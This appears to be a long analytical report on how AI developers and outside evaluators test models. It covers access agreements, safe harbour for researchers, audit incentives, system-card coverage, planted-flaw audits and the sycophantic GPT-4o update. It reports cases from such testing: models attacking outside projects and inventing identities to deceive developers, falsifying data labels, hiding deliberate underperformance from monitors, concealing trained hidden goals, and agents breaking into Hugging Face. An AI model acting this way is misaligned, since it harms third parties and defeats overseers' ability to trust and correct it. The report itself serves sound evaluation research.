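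The point about authority is hard to rebut, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't stop a release or require anyone to answer a question. Still, METR's November review gave the public information that the developer would not have volunteered, and if that counts as a check, Gyges goes too far. There doesn't seem to be a public case of a developer withdrawing an evaluator's access because it disliked a finding. That could mean developers tolerate criticism, or that evaluators stop short of criticism that developers wouldn't tolerate.

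### The 2026 agreements compared

Evaluators' freedom depends on details that terms like "independent testing" leave out. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

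| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | What it can see | Who may redact | Who may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's pilot with four developers | Risks from agents that developers use internally | Their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information | Each developer, for its own information | METR, without the developers' approval |
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models, including their effect on the pace of research | Internal tools and data | Anthropic, for non-public information | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
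| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, plus some researchers | OpenAI, for confidential information | Apollo, in two reports |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI, for confidential information | METR |
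| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI, for non-public information | Transluce, but only about released models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The internal workings of models | OpenAI, for confidential information | Goodfire, although its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

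OpenAI agreed on a subject with each of its evaluators and left them some freedom within it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for METR, which can set its own priorities within one training run and the agreed access. OpenAI had earlier described independent evaluation as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. Choosing its own methods is useful to an evaluator, but doesn't let it investigate a different problem. If METR's staff suspected that a consumer chatbot was encouraging patients to stop their medicine, studying the agreed training run might not help them find out.

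OpenAI's access terms are also narrower than the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce rejects that description of its own six-week pilot. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

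Apollo can speak to OpenAI employees, but OpenAI has to approve them in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to mention a problem quietly will probably not do it this way, because employees know that OpenAI can learn who is talking to the evaluators. OpenAI told reporters that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment. Both points are fair, and the access is still deeper than most outsiders have had before.

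Apollo also can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives Apollo a reason to spend its four months on questions it can answer from documents and experiments, even where an engineer could have pointed to a more serious problem in conversation. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

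Redaction rights are now common, but their conditions differ. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. By contrast, METR's pilot report explicitly mentioned redactions only if METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note to readers.

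METR's later work at Anthropic came with a stronger right to disclose redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) rightly emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but readers who can't see the main evidence still have to trust METR's judgement.

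Transluce's agreement has the strictest publication limit, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can test at least one such model, but a researcher who wants public credit has a reason to spend more time on released models. This restriction could matter a great deal, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation. However, OpenAI must share Transluce's full, unredacted findings with the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

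Transluce will also report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. Other evaluators should adopt this term. When a report doesn't mention a subject, readers normally can't tell whether the evaluator ignored it or the developer refused access. A list of refusals would show which happened, and would make each refusal slightly more embarrassing for the developer.

### Legal risk for independent researchers

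Unpaid researchers have no contract to negotiate, so they work under the same terms of service as any customer. Those terms often prohibit bypassing safeguards, automatically collecting large amounts of output, or producing harmful content. A researcher who studies jailbreaks may have to do all three. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that the threat of account suspension or a lawsuit discourages research that would benefit the public.

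In the best-known case, the film artist Reid Southen showed in the winter of 2023–24 that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney suspended his account, then suspended the new ones he opened to continue. A company loses little by suspending an account, but the suspension can end a project that depends on repeating the same prompts over several months.

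Lawsuits against researchers who test AI models are much harder to find, so legal risk probably deters people mainly through uncertainty. Researchers have some protection in the United States, where the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law against hacking in 2021 and the Department of Justice told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the department defined that research as work on security flaws or vulnerabilities. Its policy therefore favours testing a model for leaked data over testing it for bias, which the policy covers less clearly. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

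Researchers who ask for permission to test closed models may get no answer. Feffer and colleagues requested it for their experiment on instructions, heard nothing back and left those models untested, although a follow-up check did include a proprietary model. The developers may have decided to ignore the requests, or nobody may have read them. Either way, the researchers had better information about models that anyone can download than about the closed models that most people use.

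This pattern probably extends well beyond one team. A doctoral student with two years of funding can start work on an open-weight model today, but might have to wait a month to use a closed one and then risk a ban halfway through. The open model is therefore the sensible choice for the student, even though it would be poorly suited to a study of emotional dependence, where the interface, memory and reminders of a popular chatbot may matter as much as the model.

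### Safe harbour and flaw disclosure

Safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues separate a legal promise not to sue from a technical promise not to suspend accounts. Researchers need both, since someone who can't be sued but has lost access still can't finish the work. Longpre and colleagues also ask for a proper appeals process for suspended accounts, and they suggest that developers let independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers to keep criminals from claiming protection. A developer that does all the vetting itself could admit only people it expects to be friendly.

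OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, although the boundaries remained unclear. That is encouraging but limited evidence that developers will accept such terms. A developer's promise also binds only that developer, so it doesn't protect a researcher from a prosecutor, a partner company whose tool the agent uses, or a user whose data turns up in the results.

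In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommend three changes:

- Researchers would submit standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers could reproduce and rank the flaws more easily.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal safe harbour. These would borrow from bug bounties but cover more than security.
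- A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other developers and the companies that build on their models.

Developers seldom seem to share the reports they receive, and safe harbour can't solve that problem. Under the third proposed change, one report could lead to several fixes. The pharmacist who noticed an assistant agreeing with a patient could send her example once, instead of finding the right form at every developer and guessing whether flattery counts as a vulnerability.

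A shared database of working attacks would be an attractive target for criminals. Recipients of its reports would also have different fixes and deadlines, so one early announcement could expose everybody else. People in software security have coordinated disclosure for decades despite these problems, usually by keeping details confidential until the affected companies have had time to respond. That method suits a jailbreak fairly well, but it works less well for a general tendency to flatter users, because there is no particular date on which that flaw is fixed.

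Neither proposal would pay researchers to do neglected work. Safe harbour removes a penalty and a better form saves time, but a researcher who spends six months studying chatbot use still needs a salary. The changes would probably most help researchers who already want to do the work but fear the consequences.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Factories in India provide the best evidence on whether evaluators become more honest when their clients stop choosing and paying them. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to commission a pollution audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal emissions risked losing the client.

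Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Roughly half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
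- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulate matter, but the researchers' own measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

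Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so it is unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest people. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed because they were introduced together. The fixed fee was also high enough to cover real measurements, whereas some auditors under the old system charged too little to do the job properly.

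### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI testing

Central payment is the easiest of these changes to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their revenue, and the fund could pay evaluators regardless of what they found. That would help commercial evaluators most. It would do little for METR, which already refuses company money but depends on developers for access. A fund can't provide that access unless developers are required to grant it.

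The law required Gujarat's plants to accept an audit, and the regulator could punish a plant that broke pollution limits. The companies in METR's pilot could leave at any time, and an AI developer that disliked its randomly assigned evaluator could decline to take part. Random assignment therefore needs a legal requirement, or at least an agreement that developers would be embarrassed to break. It also needs enough qualified evaluators. Assigning a biosecurity group to examine bias would waste time, so a scheme would have to draw evaluators at random within each speciality, and some may have only two or three credible teams.

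Back-checks are harder to apply to AI systems. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Some other risks are easier to back-check. A second team can repeat a test for leaked data or a fixed set of jailbreaks, although it needs enough trials to allow for random variation in the answers.

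The Gujarat experiment also addressed a different problem, because its auditors knew what to measure and lied about the results. AI evaluators may honestly report everything they find and still not look for flattery. Better payment rules would give them less reason to slant their reports, but whoever ran the central fund would decide which failures to pay evaluators to look for. A fund that paid only for tests of weapons and cyberattacks would influence what evaluators look for about as strongly as a developer does.

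Back-checks could help with this fault if the second team searched afresh instead of repeating the first team's tests. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If one team finds A flaws, a second finds B, and C of them appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

total flaws ≈ A × B / C

Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 6 are the same. The estimated total is 50 flaws (20 × 15 ÷ 6). The teams have found 29 different ones, so about 21 remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams with the same instructions and incentives will find too many of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. A fund could reduce this problem by choosing a second team with a different background and giving it a broader task, such as nurses and social workers after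 a team of security engineers.

### The case for insiders

Independence is of little use to outsiders who can't see where the problem is. Insiders know how the developer trained the model, which complaints keep recurring and which safeguards the team added in a hurry. An engineer who knows that the company trained an assistant partly on users' ratings might suspect flattery immediately, while the pharmacist, as an outsider, has to find it by chance.

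Red teams with inside access can also run tests that outsiders can't. Anthropic's rerun of 9,000 requests from its own staff required private records of real work. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company uses it, which nobody can check through a public chatbot. Von Arx also wants evaluators to be able to interview employees, because they "help you find your blind spots".

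The third advantage of insiders is that they can get problems fixed. An employee can show a failure to the person responsible for the training data and try a fix the same afternoon, while an outside report may wait for weeks as people decide who should handle it. Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is meant to keep this advantage, since its findings go mainly to researchers who can act on them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also notes The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. A partner with that kind of relationship to a developer may be excellent at finding flaws but still be the wrong organisation to certify that few remain.

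Insiders don't always have the power to fix what they find, as Jones discovered at Microsoft. They probably have the most influence when the fix is cheap and nobody has announced a launch date. They have the least when the failure makes money, such as a chatbot so agreeable that its users keep coming back. An employee who finds such a failure needs to be able to tell someone who doesn't report to the product's manager, such as a board committee, a regulator or an on-site evaluator whom staff can approach without asking permission.

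## What published red-team reports show about coverage

The public learns what red teams found mainly from reports that developers choose to publish. In January 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products and illustrated them with five cases. Besides the jailbreak hidden in a picture and the automated scammer, they described a chatbot's replies to a user in distress, gender bias in generated images, and an outdated video component that left an application open to attack. Readers can't tell how typical these failures were, because Microsoft counted operations and products but didn't report how many hours it spent on each class of failure or what its testers looked for and didn't find.

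Developers have since published much more detail, mostly in system cards for single models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is broad enough to show which areas the company brought in specialists for and which it disclosed nothing about.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

| What the tests looked for in Astra | Outside testers | People or hours disclosed | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
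| Ability to help with cyberattacks | Irregular, a security lab | Not stated | Solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware |
| Ability to help with biological weapons | SecureBio | Not stated | The highest scores SecureBio had seen on its virology questions |
| Jailbreaks | Four unnamed organisations | Not stated | None that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Prompt injection | Gray Swan | Not stated | 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
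| Harmful actions no attacker prompted | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Three days for Apollo, not stated for UK AISI | Simulated attacks on outside software projects, and a few falsified data labels |
| False output | None named | Not stated | Fewer errors than the previous model |
| Emotional dependence | None named | Not stated | Fewer unsafe replies than the previous model |
| Bias | No section | | |
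| Flattery | No section | | |

OpenAI disclosed the computing power behind part of its automated search for jailbreaks. It used about 200,000 hours on graphics processors just to run Astra, equivalent to a little over eight days on a thousand processors. This was a serious effort, but readers can't tell how many attacks OpenAI tried or how it divided them between biology and cybersecurity. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them.

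We know less about the four outside organisations because OpenAI didn't publish their instructions or say how it paid them. It gave them feedback on which layer of its defences had blocked each attack, and asked them for jailbreaks that got past its policies without making the model much less capable. They have worked with OpenAI across several launches, which OpenAI presents as an advantage because they know its policies and have refined their methods, but which also means that they depend on repeat business.

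The classes lower in the table got automated scores. For false output, OpenAI used conversations that people had flagged as containing errors, and checked whether Astra made the same mistakes or new ones. For emotional dependence, simulated users held long conversations with the model, and OpenAI checked every reply instead of only the last one. That design could catch a slow drift like the one the pharmacist found, if OpenAI's policy covers it. But the flagged conversations cover only topics where a user noticed an error, and OpenAI built the simulations around cases its earlier models had handled badly. Neither test is likely to reveal an entirely new kind of failure.

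Another OpenAI test produced a result close to the pharmacist's finding. In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", an added cue, apparently the patient's own view, shifted Astra's answers, but the model's written reasoning made them look independent of the cue. OpenAI used the test to measure whether a monitor could detect the influence by reading the reasoning, and reported this evidence of flattery in a chapter on monitoring. It didn't report whether the new answers were worse for patients.

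Anthropic divides its effort in a similar way. The table of contents in one of its system cards lists external red teaming and a live bug bounty under prompt injection. It lists child safety, mental health and bias as evaluations, and their headings don't mention outside testers. Bias and election integrity get about six pages, mental health about five and child safety about three. Page counts are a poor measure of hours spent, but these sections show that Anthropic measures some forms of bias that have no section in OpenAI's card.

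Anthropic gives much more detail about its biology tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's November model with looser safeguards. The exercise had two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. If all 32 participants worked the full 16 hours, the exercise took 512 hours of expert time. Twenty-seven of them said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, yet no report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

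Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model didn't reach the next risk threshold for biology, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have reached it. Readers therefore know how much effort went into the exercise and how it turned out, but not what result would have counted as bad.

### Why some risks get specialists

Company safety frameworks explain much of this pattern. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI assigns each new model a level in each category, so someone has to test the model in all three. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. That rating required stronger safeguards, which gave red teams more to attack.

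The tracked categories have also become more prominent. They come last in the Astra card, after the everyday safety tests, but near the front of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published for the November launch, likewise singled out the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

Even a risk that a report names can get little testing. All ten capability tests that OpenAI lists under "Biological and Chemical" are about biology. OpenAI considers biological attacks potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritizes biology and uses those results to set the level for both. This may be a sensible use of limited time, but the heading suggests broader coverage than the tests provide.

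Law also gives companies a reason to test for severe risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, which it defines by large numbers of casualties or very costly damage. The European Commission's Code of Practice names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework has a category for cybersecurity but none for manipulation, which suggests that law alone doesn't decide what companies test. OpenAI may still assess manipulation in documents that it sends to regulators.

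Prompt injection isn't a tracked category, so frameworks also can't explain why it gets so much attention. The reason is probably commercial pressure, because few customers will trust an agent that strangers can hijack.

Incidents also strongly influence coverage. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that tempts a model to attack the testing equipment when its assigned task is too hard. UK AISI based a new test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit prompted the change, but it fits Ross Anderson's argument about who bears the loss.

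The difference over bias is harder to explain this way. Both companies have frameworks that concentrate on catastrophic risks, but only one gives bias a section. For failures outside the frameworks, a company's habits and the interests of particular employees may matter more than written rules. Developers in other countries face different laws, so the pattern might differ there.

### When a report mentions no failure

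A failure can be missing from a system card because nobody looked for it, because testers looked and found nothing, or because the developer left it out. The Astra card contains examples of all three.

OpenAI's staff noticed agents contacting other agents that worked for the same user in Codex, but no measurement in the card covers this behaviour. UK AISI ran out of time to test how well Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks, so it made no claim about this ability. OpenAI and UK AISI disclosed these gaps, but nobody wrote a similar note about bias, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI didn't test for it, tested and found nothing worth reporting, or published the results elsewhere.

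A search that finds nothing can also be misleading. In the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, Astra had to solve extremely hard hacking problems, and OpenAI planted an easier target in the surrounding equipment. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, but that may not mean it stays within the limits of its task.

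UK AISI tested for the same general tendency in a different way and found it. It gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how far that affected its behaviour. Even so, OpenAI's test, which found no cases, clearly didn't cover the whole class of behaviour.

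Apollo's results also show that many runs can leave a model's alignment uncertain. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.015%. But in its reasoning, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. More runs would have narrowed the statistical range without solving either problem.

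OpenAI also withheld the product names and attack details for previously unknown vulnerabilities that Astra found in a browser and an operating system. Its chapter on safeguards summarises a longer internal report, which includes material that could help attackers. These omissions are reasonable, and readers at least know that something is missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the scope of redactions among the areas where the company had changed its policy. Omitting findings without notice is much worse, because readers can't tell the omission from a clean result.

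A report can also change after people have read it. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three days in September. It corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, removed a chart that had caused confusion, and added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

### What a coverage statement needs

Developers could clear up much of this uncertainty with a short statement for each failure class, giving the hours spent, the instructions, the rule for stopping, and the searches that found nothing. Here are two invented examples:

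| | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | Flattery of patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours | 1,200, by six security specialists | 6, by one generalist |
| Instructions | Find one method that works on 20 listed tasks | Report any worrying health advice |
| Stopping rule | Stop after six weeks | Stop at the first clear example, or after six hours |
| Result | None found | None found |

Without the first three rows, the two results would look equally reassuring.

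The number of hours spent testing matters most when testers find nothing. At the rate in Anthropic's public challenge, about one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would find none 87% of the time if they searched for 500 hours, but only 7% of the time if they searched for 10,000. Readers can't tell which of these is closer to the time that OpenAI's four outside organisations spent searching.

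Instructions affect a red team's results, as the experiment by Feffer and colleagues showed, and so does the definition of success. OpenAI counts a jailbreak only if it leaves the model capable, so testers can't claim credit for an attack that makes the model too confused to be useful. But this also means that "none found" doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work but weaken the model.

The stopping rule, which determines when a team ends its testing, is easy to overlook. Two teams testing different models might each report one serious failure. If the first team stopped when it found the failure, after five hours, and the second kept going for 500 hours and found nothing else, the second model looks about a hundred times harder to break. The two models would look the same in a report that gives only the number of findings.

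Apollo's two-paragraph contribution to the Astra card comes close to a good coverage statement. Apollo disclosed the length of its testing window, the kind of access it had, the number of test environments, the number of runs in its main example and its doubts about the results. It left out the exact prompts and the number of people who worked on the tests. Other testers could easily disclose the same details.

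Developers might object that publishing the hours spent testing each risk would show attackers where to look. This is a fair concern for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where a developer could publish broad ranges and give the exact figures to an evaluator. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the hours spent on bias or flattery, which harm people without any attacker.

Hours are also easy to inflate, which is a more serious problem. If customers or regulators started to compare developers by hours, some developers would probably add cheap automated testing to neglected classes and count those hours in full. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem. An hour from someone who understands medicines is also far more useful than an hour from someone who doesn't, at least for finding the pharmacist's flaw. A better measure would show what the testing achieves.

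### Tests with planted flaws

One way to get such a measure is to plant a flaw and see whether the testers find it. Airports test their security staff this way, by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. Because the organisers know the flaw is there, they can attribute a miss to the search rather than to the system.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known exercise of this kind for AI, which Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. The training material described 52 supposed quirks of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit the quirks, even ones it hadn't practised, and to avoid admitting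 its goal when people asked.

Four teams then investigated the model for up to three days without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They combined searches of the data, conversations with the model, and tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, like an ordinary customer, and didn't find the goal.

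Four teams are too few to give a precise success rate, and the fourth team may have failed partly for reasons other than its access. Still, the result supports the case for insiders. It also suggests that the many outsiders who can only send prompts may miss a flaw even when they have days to look and know that something is probably wrong.

A success rate from planted flaws tells us how much to trust a clean result. Let P be the chance that a flaw exists before anyone looks, and s the chance that the team would find it if it did. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is

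P(1 − s) / (P(1 − s) + 1 − P)

The numerator is the chance that the flaw exists and the team misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the flaw doesn't exist. If P is 20% and the team finds 75% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance that the flaw exists to about 6%. If the team finds only 13% of flaws, a clean result lowers it only to about 18%, so we learn almost nothing from the search.

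The 13% figure comes from *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, which describes AI agents that Anthropic built later in 2025 to investigate models. A single agent discovered the goal from the earlier exercise in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%, which would lower the chance in the example to about 13%. Today's agents are far more capable, so these rates are probably out of date, but a developer that replaces people with agents should measure the new rate before relying on the agents' clean results.

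*AuditBench*, a 2026 successor, tested many more flaws. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it wouldn't disclose when asked, such as flattering deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator did best with tools that sent the model a wide variety of prompts, and some tools that worked well alone didn't help the investigator much. The behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them from written documents than in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour.

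That last result raises doubts about the whole method. A success rate measured on planted flaws is reliable only for similar flaws, and nobody knows how similar planted flaws are to those that arise by accident. Testers in these exercises also expect to find something, so they may search harder than they would on an ordinary release. Organisers could reduce this second problem by including some models with no planted flaw.

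Developers can avoid artificial flaws by reusing real ones. OpenAI has a set of 41 bugs from its own research that took its staff hours or days to solve. For six of them, a model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training set-ups without any hint about what to look for. Astra solved 32 of the 41. OpenAI didn't give a separate score for the six, though that score would have been the most useful for judging an AI red team.

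OpenAI used the same idea to test its monitors. It told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that hid deliberate failure. A report that gave only the number of alarms in ordinary use would not have shown this weakness.

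Planted flaws could also change what red teams look for. A manager can't easily reward a tester for investigating flattery if nobody knows how much there is to find. But if the developer sometimes gives the team a version of the model trained to flatter patients, the manager can check who notices and pay them a bonus. If testers don't know which class of flaw will be planted next, they have a reason to search for every class. The developer would have to pay for the extra training, keep the planted flaws secret from its red team, and choose flaws outside the list of risks it already worries about.

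## Failures that receive little search

Piao and colleagues made the broadest comparison between the flaws that AI vendors accept reports about and the failures that people experience. They took 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept the 320 that involved vendors in their study. To see what researchers worked on, they also classified 260 papers about attacks on AI from four leading computer security conferences between 2020 and 2024.

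Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Over half of the papers dealt with model theft, poisoned training data or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Model theft and adversarial examples accounted for less than 10% of the incidents. Piao and colleagues conclude that most public incidents concern content safety, a slight overstatement because 41% is the largest share but less than half. They also report 47% for two categories that should fall within that 41%, so the exact share is uncertain.

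Security researchers don't seem to have chosen their subjects to earn bounties. The first paper on model extraction appeared in 2016, and no vendor in the study explicitly accepted reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Publication is a likelier motive. But the sample comes entirely from security conferences. One from conferences on fairness or human-computer interaction would have included far more work on bias and psychological harm.

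A mismatch with incidents also doesn't prove that anyone is searching in the wrong place. If developers test hard for whether their models help with weapons, and fix what they find, few incidents should involve weapons. And the study covers only published policies, not what vendors' own red teams look for.

### What incident databases miss

An incident has to pass through six stages to enter a public database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the harm has to fit its definition of an incident. Differences at each stage multiply, so if a dramatic harm is twice as likely as a slow one to get through each stage, it is 64 times as likely to enter the database.

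Some harms are unlikely to be recorded in AI incident databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, and one of them requires the event to be sudden. A user's growing dependence on a chatbot fits these definitions poorly because it doesn't happen on a particular date. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), journalists also prefer surprising or controversial stories, and volunteers submit only a very small fraction of those to the databases, almost all in English.

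Trends in reported failures are no more reliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases: public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine.

These biases don't all favour one conclusion in the comparison by Piao and colleagues. The database probably contains too many cases of misinformation, because people who spread it want attention, and too few security flaws, because companies often fix them quietly. It almost certainly contains too few cases of flattery and dependence. The incidents are good evidence that content harms occur, but they don't reliably show how common each one is.

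### False answers and bias

Bounty programmes mostly pay for flaws that someone can fix, so failures with no discrete fix should receive little search. Outsiders who need to be paid do neglect false output, but developers probably don't. OpenAI's bounty rules put such issues "strictly out of scope", even though the company accounted for 26% of the company mentions in misinformation incidents, a share that partly reflects how many people use ChatGPT. Developers measure false output themselves, and most system cards now include an error rate. Customers notice wrong answers and may leave, so a company has a reason to look for them even when it can't fix the cause.

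It is less clear that bias receives little search. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Developers reported little on bias, and less over time, while outsiders covered it more widely and rigorously. In interviews, developers said that social impact work gets low priority unless it helps a product win customers or satisfies a legal requirement.

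That is unusually direct evidence that incentives matter, although it covers only what developers report, and they may test more than that. The outsiders' work is evidence that bias isn't neglected overall. Anyone with ordinary access can send a model a thousand matched job applications, and academics can publish the results. A few vendors also encourage such testing. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, gives bounty hunters a sample query for testing bias. However, outsiders can't trace the bias to the training data, and the developers who could do so have less and less to report.

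### The flattering GPT-4o update

There is stronger evidence that flattery has been neglected, because OpenAI has explained in detail how it failed to look for it. On 24 April 2025, the company began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested the update.

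During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model towards agreement. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI reviewed new versions by running automated tests of ability and behaviour, having experienced staff talk to the model, carrying out safety tests, and giving the model to a small number of users to see whether they liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and had no test for flattery in the release process. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of that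 process. The company reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and its account doesn't mention a red team examining this update.

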